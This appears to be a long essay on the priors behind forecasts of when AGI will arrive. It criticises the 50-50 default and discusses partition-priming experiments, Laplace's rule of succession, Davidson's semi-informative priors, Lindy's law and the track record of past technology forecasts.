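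The method requires a similar choice for dates. We could require that the answer not depend on the year from which we start counting, which gives every year equal probability. Or we could require that it not depend on whether we measure the wait in years or decades, which gives every doubling of the wait equal probability. Both requirements seem to describe ignorance, but they give different distributions, and neither assigns a probability of one half to every deadline.

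### Lower priors for specific claims

Many Bayesians would answer these contradictions with the rule that a more specific claim deserves a lower prior. Part of this rule is a theorem. "AI and starships" can't be more probable than "AI", since every case with both includes AI. But the theorem doesn't determine how large the difference is. If "AI" gets 50%, the pair could get 49% or 1%.

A bolder version gives a claim a probability of 1/2ⁿ if it takes *n* yes-or-no choices (bits) to specify, so each added detail halves the probability. This can't be right for claims in general, because specifying a claim also specifies its negation, which differs only by the word "not". A ten-bit claim would get 1/1,024 and its negation about the same, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. For the same reason, a claim and its negation can't both be unlikely, however long and detailed they are.

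The rule works better for complete accounts of how the world might go, because no two of them can both be true. The probability of AGI by 2100 is then the total weight of all the accounts in which AGI arrives by that date. Nobody can add up these weights, and there is no reason to expect the total to be one half.

Some defenders of the default accept most of this and keep 50% only for claims that nobody has read yet. This is harmless as a placeholder, but once a forecaster has read "AI", "AI and starships" and "AI without starships", she can't give each of them 50%, because the probabilities of the last two must add up to the probability of the first.

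### Alexander's alien starship

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander objects to counting scenarios with an example in which astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens may want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy some uranium and leave. They may be heading for Venus, or they may have died long ago. Listing a hundred such outcomes and giving each equal weight would put the chance that the aliens kill everyone at 1%, and listing another hundred would halve it.

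To show that such scenarios don't deserve equal weight, he adds one in which the aliens' religion requires them to bring gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years. That scenario obviously deserves less weight than "the aliens want to study us". He could have added that the trick works in both directions, since a more pessimistic author could list fifty ways for the aliens to kill us and only one in which they don't.

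By the same standard, "they kill everyone" and "they don't" are not equally specific, because the second covers all the other items on his list, so even odds would be as arbitrary as 1%. Alexander doesn't give even odds here. He says he isn't sure which base rate to use, but that he won't jump to zero. For human extinction from AI he gives 33%, which he presents as the result of long thought. So when he can see what the alternatives contain, he neither counts them nor defaults to 50%. His 50% for bloxors is compatible with this, since nobody can compare how specific two meaningless statements are.

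The difficulty is his 50-50 for human-level AI, a question he understands very well. He could defend it by saying that "yes" and "no" are about equally specific answers to whether AI will arrive by 2100, but that depends on the date. With a deadline of 2022, "yes" would have been by far the more specific answer, since it left only a single year for AI to arrive. With a deadline of 3000, "no" would be more specific, since it would rule out ten centuries of possible arrivals. The two answers may be equally specific for some year in between, but saying that year is 2100 requires an estimate of when AI will arrive. He is consistent only if he has made that estimate, in which case his 50-50 comes from the estimate and not from the default.

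### How the listed cases pull people's estimates

Psychologists have found that ordinary people's estimates also shift with the partition. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich described the same event to participants in two ways and asked for its probability. Some gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two cases, Sunday hotter or not, and a starting point of 1/2. Others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases and a starting point of 1/7.

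Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, collected the rather sparse figures from the original experiments and repeated four of the five. In the experiment that included the Sunday question, 41 people saw the yes-or-no wording and 53 saw the wording that suggests a list. Exactly equal shares, such as 1/7 for Sunday, made up 19% of answers to the yes-or-no wording and 49% of answers to the list wording. Answers of one half made up 19% with the yes-or-no wording and 8% with the list wording.

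Fox and Rottenstreich also tested a case where the list wording should raise estimates, the chance that the warmest day of the week falls on a weekday. People who think of two cases, weekday or weekend, would start at 1/2, while people who think of seven days would start at 5/7. The average answers were 61% with the two-case wording and 72% with the list wording. The higher answer is evidence that the list wording doesn't simply make everything sound less likely.

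In another of their experiments, 144 people chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if General Motors rose more than any of the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index. The gamble pays more than $10 on average only if its chance of success is above 20%. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the gamble, compared with 11% with the other wording.

For the replication, Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online, assigned each of them at random to one wording and gave everyone all the questions. They changed some details, such as replacing General Motors with IBM because General Motors had left the index. The median estimates were:

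| Event | Starting points suggested by the two wordings | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, list wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 1/2 and 1/7 | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan comes top of a lacrosse league of seven | 1/2 and 1/7 | 20% | 15% |
| IBM rises most of thirty stocks | 1/2 and 1/30 | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 1/2 and 5/7 | 60% | 71% |
| One of 100 applicants gets one of ten jobs | 1/2 and 1/10 | 70% | 50% |

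The differences are all in the direction Fox and Rottenstreich predicted, but they are smaller than in 2003, and the one for IBM could easily be due to chance. The gamble showed no effect, with 21% taking it under the yes-or-no wording and 24% under the other. This time, though, participants received a flat fee and had no chance of winning the $50. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful.

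The wording alone didn't determine people's answers. Only about a fifth of those who saw the yes-or-no version of the Sunday question answered within five points of 50%, presumably because everyone knows that a week has seven days. The last row of the table is more worrying for forecasters, because the wording moved the median by twenty points even though the participants had relevant information. They knew that there were ten jobs for a hundred applicants, and they had read part of a letter that called this applicant bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways.

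In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found the same pull toward equal probabilities for separate events and for continuous quantities, which include arrival dates. They suggest that people start by giving each case in front of them an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. The pull was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible, even though their work includes eliciting such estimates from others.

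The pattern need not be irrational. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people form probability judgments, explains it with a prior that gives the *M* listed cases equal weight. In its simplest form, someone who can recall *n* relevant occasions, *k* of which favour the event, answers (*k* + 1)/(*n* + *M*). If she recalls none, she answers 1/2 when two cases are listed and 1/7 when seven are. If she recalls seventy weeks, and Sunday was the hottest day in ten of them, she answers 15.3% with two cases and 14.3% with seven, so the wording hardly matters. For a technology that has never existed, *n* is zero or close to it, so on this model the wording matters most for the questions where people use the 50-50 default.

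Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their ranges also shifted with the number of cases.

### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

A person who answers 50% may not be stating a probability. Several surveys had asked people to write down the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and had found a suspicious cluster of answers at exactly 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) report two studies in which the cluster appeared when people could write any number but vanished when they had to choose from a printed scale of explicit options. They propose that some people wrote 50 because they were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", by which they meant that they had no idea.

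Similar respondents gave other answers when they had a printed scale, which suggests that the people who said "fifty-fifty" did have an opinion about breast cancer but didn't express it. If they had said it because 50% is the correct number for someone with no idea, as a defender of the default could argue, the scale should have made no difference, since it offered numbers too.

The cluster also distorts averages. If a group's true answers average 5% and a fifth of its members write 50 to mean "don't know", the group's mean rises to 14%. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) therefore worked on ways to redistribute the surplus answers at 50 before the results are used in a risk analysis. The format matters for readers as well as respondents. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, an experiment with 1,202 people,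 Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that the cluster was less of a problem when forecasts contained numbers than when they used only verbal phrases.

An easy way to find out what a forecaster means by giving a technology a 50% chance is to ask her about other deadlines. If she says 20% for 2050, 50% for 2100 and 70% for 2200, she has a view about when it will arrive, and others can argue with that view. If she says 50% for all three, she most likely means that she doesn't know.

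## Priors over arrival dates

An arrival-date prior is a probability distribution over when, if ever, a technology will first exist. A forecaster sketches one when she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, 50% by 2100 and 70% by 2200. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a 30% chance that AGI first arrives between 2051 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it first arrives between 2101 and 2200. The remaining 30% is the chance that it arrives after 2200 or never.

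Such a distribution keeps her answers consistent, but she still needs a reason to choose it. The oldest general method relies only on how long people have been trying without success.

### The rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession uses the record of past trials to estimate the chance that the next one will succeed. If *s* of *n* trials have succeeded, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of recorded sunrises and, as Norton tells it, expressed the result as a bet on another sunrise at odds of about 1.8 million to one.

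A technology that doesn't exist yet has a record made up entirely of failures. Suppose each year of effort has the same unknown probability *p* of success, and that before the effort begins, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years fail too, once the first *n* have failed. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore

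*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2021, the field had gone 65 years without achieving AGI, and 79 years remained until 2100, so the rule gives AGI by 2100 a probability of 79/145, or 54%. For starships, a forecaster might count from 1958, when American engineers began work on Project Orion, a spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions. That makes 63 years without a starship, which gives a probability of 79/143, or 55%.

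| Deadline, as seen from 2021 | AI, counted from 1956 | Starships, counted from 1958 | AI, counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 31% | 31% | 74% |
| 2071 | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| 2100 | 54% | 55% | 89% |
| 2200 | 73% | 74% | 95% |
| 3000 | 94% | 94% | 99% |

The rule comes close to Alexander's 50-50 for AI by 2100 only because of where the deadline falls. It gives a probability of one half when the number of years left until the deadline is one more than the number of years of failure so far. For AI, counting from 1956, that deadline is 2087. For Souf's deadline of 2071, the rule gives 43%.

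The formula also can't distinguish AI from starships, which was the purpose of Alexander's contrast. It doesn't include money, speed of progress or the laws of physics. The physicist Miguel Alcubierre proposed a warp drive in 1994, and counting from that year gives faster-than-light travel a 79/107, or 74%, chance of arriving by 2100. That is higher than the formula's figure for AI, even though the drive seems physically impossible, because fewer years have passed without success.

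The last column shows how much depends on the start date. In 2012 neural networks with many layers began to win image-recognition contests, and a forecaster might reasonably think that serious attempts at AGI began then. If she counts only the nine failures since then, her estimate for 2100 rises to 89%. The researcher Tom Davidson advises in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* starting the count when the event becomes markedly more likely than before. This is sensible for nuclear war, which was impossible until two countries had the weapons. But to follow this advice for AGI, the forecaster must first decide when AGI became markedly more likely, which is a large part of what she wanted to use the rule for.

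### What the uniform prior assumes

Before any failures, when *n* is 0, the rule of succession gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial, whether a trial lasts a month, a year or a century. The rule therefore still uses the 50-50 default, but only for the first trial, and the forecaster has to decide how long that trial is.

Her choice of trial length strongly affects the early probabilities. The chance of success in the first ten years is 120/121 (99%) with one-month trials, 10/11 (91%) with one-year trials and 5/6 (83%) with two-year trials, but nobody in 1956 had grounds for any of these figures.

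The trouble comes from treating every value of *p* as equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that a uniform prior gives the same weight to success rates between 0 and 0.0001 as to rates between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many real processes rarely succeed, but hardly any have a success rate in the second range. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, adds that even in Laplace's day, "always" and "never" may have deserved extra weight as answers to how often the sun rises.

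The uniform prior gives zero probability to a technology never arriving if people keep attempting it. As *m* grows, the chance of continued failure, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), shrinks towards zero, so the prior implies that even a warp drive will eventually arrive if people keep trying to build one. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) describes the same result for patterns that have held without exception. Laplace's rule gives such a pattern no chance of holding forever, however long it has already held, which most people find hard to accept.

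The philosopher C. D. Broad avoided infinity by imagining an urn with a fixed number of balls. If the first *m* balls drawn are black, the chance that all *n* balls are black is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), according to Zabell's (1989) history of the rule. Each ball can stand for a year between 1956 and 2100, with a black ball for each year in which AGI does not arrive. If the first 65 of the 144 balls are black, the chance that the rest are black is 66/145, or 46%, which equals the chance of no AGI by 2100 in the calculation above. Broad's version gives a positive probability to AGI never arriving, but only because the number of balls is finite.

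A forecaster could instead set aside some probability for "never", but this works badly with a uniform prior. Suppose she gives "never" 20% in 1956 and spreads the other 80% uniformly over *p*. Under the uniform part, success was likely to come almost at once, and 65 failures had a probability of only 1/66. By 2021 her probability for "never" has therefore risen to 94%, and her probability of AGI by 2100 is 3%. The same uniform prior and the same record give either 54% or 3%, depending on whether she allowed for impossibility.

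### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's most thorough treatment of the problem is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956. Each year she learns only how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asks what she should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive, without knowing what existing AI systems can do.

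In "Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson begins with Laplace's rule, counting each year from 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures up to 2020, the rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036. He rejects this answer because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, and people knew before 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. Laplace's rule leaves out this knowledge and lowers the probability only as failures accumulate. Because it starts too high, its later estimates are also too high.

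His repair is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability herself. If she sets it at 1/*N* and keeps the single imaginary success, the chance of arrival in the next *m* years after *n* failures becomes

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. With *N* = 300, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036. The median wait, measured from the start of the effort, is *N* − 1 years, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that AGI will take about three centuries, though with very wide uncertainty. The result also no longer depends on the length of a trial, because a forecaster who switches from years to months will choose a first-trial probability about a twelfth as large.

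To choose *N*, Davidson looks at four reference classes, meaning sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect:

| Reference class | What he takes from it | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
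| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures falls in a given year | About 1/170 |

He finds the first class the most informative, though he has to adjust for the fact that it contains only successes. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and takes 1/300 as his central value.

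If we extend his formula to cover 2021 to 2100, these values give a probability of AGI between 7% and 33%, with a central estimate of 18%. Reaching exactly 50% requires *N* = 15, which means believing that in 1956 AGI had a one in fifteen chance of arriving within a year and an even chance of arriving within fourteen years. Davidson thinks a first-year probability above 1/50 would be hard to justify. If we consider only calendar time and the failure to build AGI so far, his reference classes don't support even odds of AGI by 2100.

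Past failures lower the chance of success less than people tend to assume. If someone starts by giving AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year, 64 years without success reduce her estimate for the next year only to 1/364, because she never expected quick success. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have thought from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, since the decades of failure can't justify so low an estimate on their own.

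### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since the field had a handful of researchers in 1956 and many thousands by 2020. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same answer as with calendar-year trials. His typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. AI grew faster, by about 11% a year if the number of published papers is a guide, so its trials came about two and a half times as quickly. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 159, and the next 16 as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/498, or 8%.

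Davidson's last kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system so far. The price of computation fell by a factor of about a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020, and spending on single systems was also rising fast. GPT-3, the largest language model he considers, cost about $4.6 million to train. He supposes that by 2036 the price will fall another hundredfold and someone will spend between $100 million and $100 billion on one system. Many trials would then occur within a few years, and his central estimate rises to 15%.

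Part of that 15% comes from comparisons with biology. One guess gives AGI an even chance by the time a system has used as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another sets the even chance at the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The evolutionary guess produces the higher probability for 2036, 17% against 12%, even though it requires far more computation. GPT-3 had already used about 3 × 10²³ operations, so someone who made the first guess expected AGI by about 2020 and has to lower her estimate when it doesn't come. Davidson starts the evolutionary count only at 10²¹ operations, the amount he thinks is necessary to run and debug a brain-sized program, so hardly any trials have failed yet on that count.

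| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates the weights with Bayes' theorem, which lowers the weight of models that made AGI likely before 2020. His overall estimate is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Starting with a low first-trial probability also solves the problem with "never". Someone who starts with 20% on impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300 ends up with 23% on impossibility in 2020, whereas Laplace's rule would have raised it to nearly 100%.

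Alexander put AGI by 2100 at 50% or more, and Davidson's central figure is 20%. The two are closer than they look because Davidson deliberately leaves out everything Alexander wanted to consult afterwards, including expert opinion and the performance of existing systems. A credence of 20% is odds of 1:4, so evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 would raise it to 50%. The 20% already accounts for growth in computation, so a forecaster who counts that growth again as part of a trend line will overestimate the probability.

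An estimate that leaves out the performance of AI systems also falls with each year that passes without AGI, even if the systems are improving. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. No system met his definition by then, so the lower figure now applies, although AI improved enormously in the same years. The isolated forecaster is right to lower her estimate because she knows only that another five years have passed without AGI. Anyone else should look at how the systems perform before doing the same.

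### Objections to the report

Davidson's model gives every trial the same unknown chance of success. Seen from 1956, this makes AGI more likely to arrive in the first year of effort than in any other, which he admits is unrealistic because research builds on earlier results. In the report, and again in his reply to two reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, he addresses this objection with an alternative model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. Early success is then very unlikely, but if he holds the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed at 25%, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 only rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

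That answer depends on not knowing how many of the achievements remain. Davidson also considers a case where we know that three are still missing after 64 years of work on each, and each follows Laplace's rule. Each has a 20% chance of success by 2036, so the chance of achieving all three by then is 0.8%, rising to 22% by 2120. Someone who believes she can name the missing pieces of AGI will therefore get a much lower near-term estimate from the same mathematics, provided the pieces are independent and no single discovery would supply several of them.

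The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions up front with papers that make the reader dig for them. The complaint is fair for a report as long as Davidson's. Its important assumptions are a start date, a first-trial probability, a kind of trial and some weights, and Davidson admits that he set most of them by intuition. Reviewers also suggested other reference classes. One thought that giving a probability to a tenth of a percentage point hid how vague the inputs were, and another did not want to rely on a single probability measure.

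The research institute Epoch AI published *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report. A reader of the LessWrong version was harsher, calling the framework useless and arguing that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials.

I think this goes too far, because the first trial is dispensable.

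Davidson points out that his formula can also be used directly as a distribution over the total effort AGI will need, without reference to trials. Setting the first-trial probability to 1/300 is nearly equivalent to assuming an even chance of AGI within three centuries of effort, with a long tail. But no experiment or record reveals what this probability should be. Davidson expects that using a different family of distributions, with the same judgments about difficulty, would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he concedes that his argument for this isn't conclusive. Changing the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 has a larger effect, multiplying the 2036 figure by six.

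### A version without trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, take another approach to trial length. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of passing without an earthquake. Byron treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into more trials moves the answer closer to one half.

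The seismologists disagree because they started with different priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave an earthquake-free decade a chance of 1/2 and Byron gave it 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil therefore replace the chance per trial with a rate λ, the average number of events per unit of time. They require the prior over λ to stay the same when the unit changes from years to days. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets this requirement, and it gives equal weight to every doubling of the rate.

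This prior has no finite total, which does no harm once at least one event has occurred. If none has, the calculation breaks down and returns a 100% chance that nothing will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil repair it by adding one imaginary success. If *T* years have passed without the event, the chance that it happens within the next *t* years is then

*t*/(*T* + *t*)

For AI counted from 1956, this gives 79/144, or 55%, by 2100. For starships it gives 56%, and for AI counted from 2012 it gives 90%. These answers are close to the earlier ones because Laplace's rule with yearly trials was already close to the limit. The new formula removes the arbitrary unit, but it keeps the arbitrary start date and is even more optimistic early on. When *T* is close to zero, it makes the event almost certain within any fixed period. Sevilla and Erdil say that the rule gives poor guidance when we have reason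 to expect a long wait and have not been watching for long.

The near-agreement with 50-50 also depends on adding one imaginary success. If we add *v* imaginary successes instead, the chance of arrival becomes 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))ᵛ. With *v* = 1/2, which matches another standard "uninformative" prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, the chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 55% to 33%, and the median date moves from 2086 to 2216. With *v* = 2, the chance rises to 80%. Davidson considers any *v* from 1/2 to 1 reasonable.

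### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without imaginary successes. Suppose we come across something that has lasted *T* years, and that we have arrived at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed, *r*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its total lifetime is *T*/*r*. It will end within the next *t* years only if *T*/*r* is less than *T* + *t*, which means that *r* must be greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

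1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the chance is one half. This is Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifetime is expected to last about as long again as it already has.

Alexander made Lindy's law his default for AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post of May 2026. He was answering people who say that every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. He agrees, but objects that this doesn't tell us when. He says the best way to find out is to understand what drives the trend, and that anyone who doesn't should fall back on Lindy's law.

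His illustration is a pair of geysers. According to the signs beside them, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. Gott's formula gives the second geyser a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting within the next hour, and the first a chance of about one in 880 million.

Alexander dates the current era of AI, in which developers improve systems by making them larger, from 2019. The trend was therefore seven years old when he wrote, and he put the chance that it would end within another two at 22%. His arithmetic is right, since 2/(7 + 2) is about 22.2%. He attributes the figure to a Pareto distribution, the family of long-tailed curves that includes Gott's formula, and adds that he doesn't know what assuming one means for AI.

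Using Gott's formula here again means choosing *v* = 1. Alexander states Lindy's law in terms of how long a process continues "on average", but with that choice the average remaining lifetime is infinite, because very long survivals are too common. Only the median equals the time so far. For the average to be seven years, we need *v* = 2. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, almost twice the 22% that *v* = 1 gives.

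The start date matters here too. Alexander mentions GPT-1, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2018, as another possible beginning. That would make the trend eight years old and the chance 20%. Counting AI improvement from 1956 gives 2/72, or 3%.

A more serious difficulty is that Lindy's law can support either side. It favours continued progress, and so an earlier AGI, if we apply it to the growth of AI capabilities, but a longer wait if we apply it to the absence of AGI, which had lasted 65 years in 2021. Both are processes of unknown duration, and ignorance alone gives us no reason to choose one over the other. We also can't turn a 78% chance that the trend lasts two more years into a probability of AGI unless we know how far the trend must go. The law is good enough for Alexander's more modest purpose, which is to shift the burden of proof to people who are sure that progress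 will stop in time.

The assumption that we arrive at a random moment is also doubtful. People argue about a trend when it is steep and in the news, which may happen early or late in its life but doesn't happen at random. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last for decades. He accepts the law for something like Christianity, whose long survival is the main reason to expect it to survive further. A seven-year-old trend in AI is more like the building, because we know a good deal about data centres, budgets and chips that helps us estimate how long it can continue.

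Alexander supports his case with examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly made this mistake about falling birth rates, energy analysts made it about solar power, and a team from the Wharton business school made it about AI capabilities in early 2026. He chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they show that the mistake is possible but not how common it is. In his own chart of airspeed records, the trend did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

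### Whether more uncertainty means later dates

Forecasters who expect AGI soon often hear that they should be less confident and predict later dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, discusses this advice in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue about forecasts based on the computation in brains and evolution.

One argument for the advice uses entropy. If we know only that the average wait is μ years, the exponential distribution has the greatest entropy. Under it, the chance of arrival, if it hasn't happened yet, is the same every year. Its entropy is 1 + ln μ, which rises with μ, so someone who moves her average from 30 years to 60 seems to become more uncertain by expecting AGI later.

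But this depends on measuring the wait in years. If she uses the logarithm of the wait instead, so that each doubling counts as one step, the two distributions have the same entropy, because changing the average shifts the curve without widening it. As with Jaynes's symmetries, the result depends on the scale, and ignorance is no reason to prefer one scale over another.

In Davidson's model, more uncertainty about how hard AGI is, represented by fewer imaginary successes, does mean later dates. Reducing the imaginary successes from 1 to 0.1, while keeping the first-trial probability at 1/300, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 1.6%. This happens because a less certain forecaster learns more from the 64 failures, which are all evidence that AGI is hard.

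A wide distribution isn't necessarily a modest one. In a comment on the dialogue, a reader, jacob_cannell, defended much of what Yudkowsky had attacked but agreed that the researcher Ajeya Cotra's biological forecast spread probability over many sub-models, most of them with little basis in engineering. Averaging such models produces a broad curve, but its width and centre both depend on which models are included.

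We can separate uncertainty from lateness by keeping the median fixed and widening the distribution on both sides. Suppose the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. About two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2 of the median in the narrower version and within a factor of 4 in the wider one.

| Median wait, from 2021 | Arrival by 2100, narrower | Arrival by 2100, wider |
|---|---|---|
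| 30 years | 92% | 76% |
| 79 years | 50% | 50% |
| 200 years | 9% | 25% |

As their uncertainty grows, someone who expects AGI well before 2100 should become less confident that it will arrive by then, and someone who expects it well after 2100 should become more confident that it will, so both estimates move towards 50%. If the distribution keeps widening without limit, the probability approaches 50% for every deadline, but only because half of the probability has moved to the immediate future and the other half beyond any date we can name.

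## What the record of past forecasts says about the default

The priors discussed so far came from reasoning about ignorance or from counting years. Working forecasters usually start with how often similar past claims came true, then adjust from that frequency. This method is the main rival to the 50-50 default, but it could also support it. If half of all serious predictions of new technology came true on time, 50% would be a sensible starting point for AI, whatever one thinks of the principle of indifference.

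Several researchers have measured how often past technology forecasts succeeded, and their results range from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference seems to depend on which forecasts they counted and what they accepted as success.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, evaluated the list after the century ended. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges from a range of scientific fields independently graded every prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the predictions counted as accurate, meaning that their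 average grade was 2 or lower.

The judges gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. They gave their worst to those of human hibernation, missile defence, and nuclear explosives for digging and mining. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the predictions Albright assessed in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright explained that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so people could foresee their progress.

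An overall rate of 45% is close to even odds, but Kahn and Wiener had been more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the first hundred higher probabilities.

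If the two futurists, among the best known of their time, had given 90% to every item, their average Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better) would have been 0.45. Someone who gave all hundred items 50%, the "stupidest possible prior", would have beaten them with a score of 0.25, because a 50% forecast can't be overconfident.

### Forecasts with a date

To answer a deadline question, a forecast has to get the timing right as well as the event. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine features of past forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts the sample at 310 forecasts that analysts could check. A forecast counted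 as a success if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while forecasters who extrapolated from data were best at predicting when. Estimating the probability of AGI by 2100 requires both kinds of prediction.

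Mullins, one of the team, later repeated the exercise for long horizons at the request of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Davidson's report. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins took 769 forecasts from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000*, and could check 435 of them. They concerned population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 succeeded (37%), compared with 41% of demographic forecasts and 18% of economic ones.

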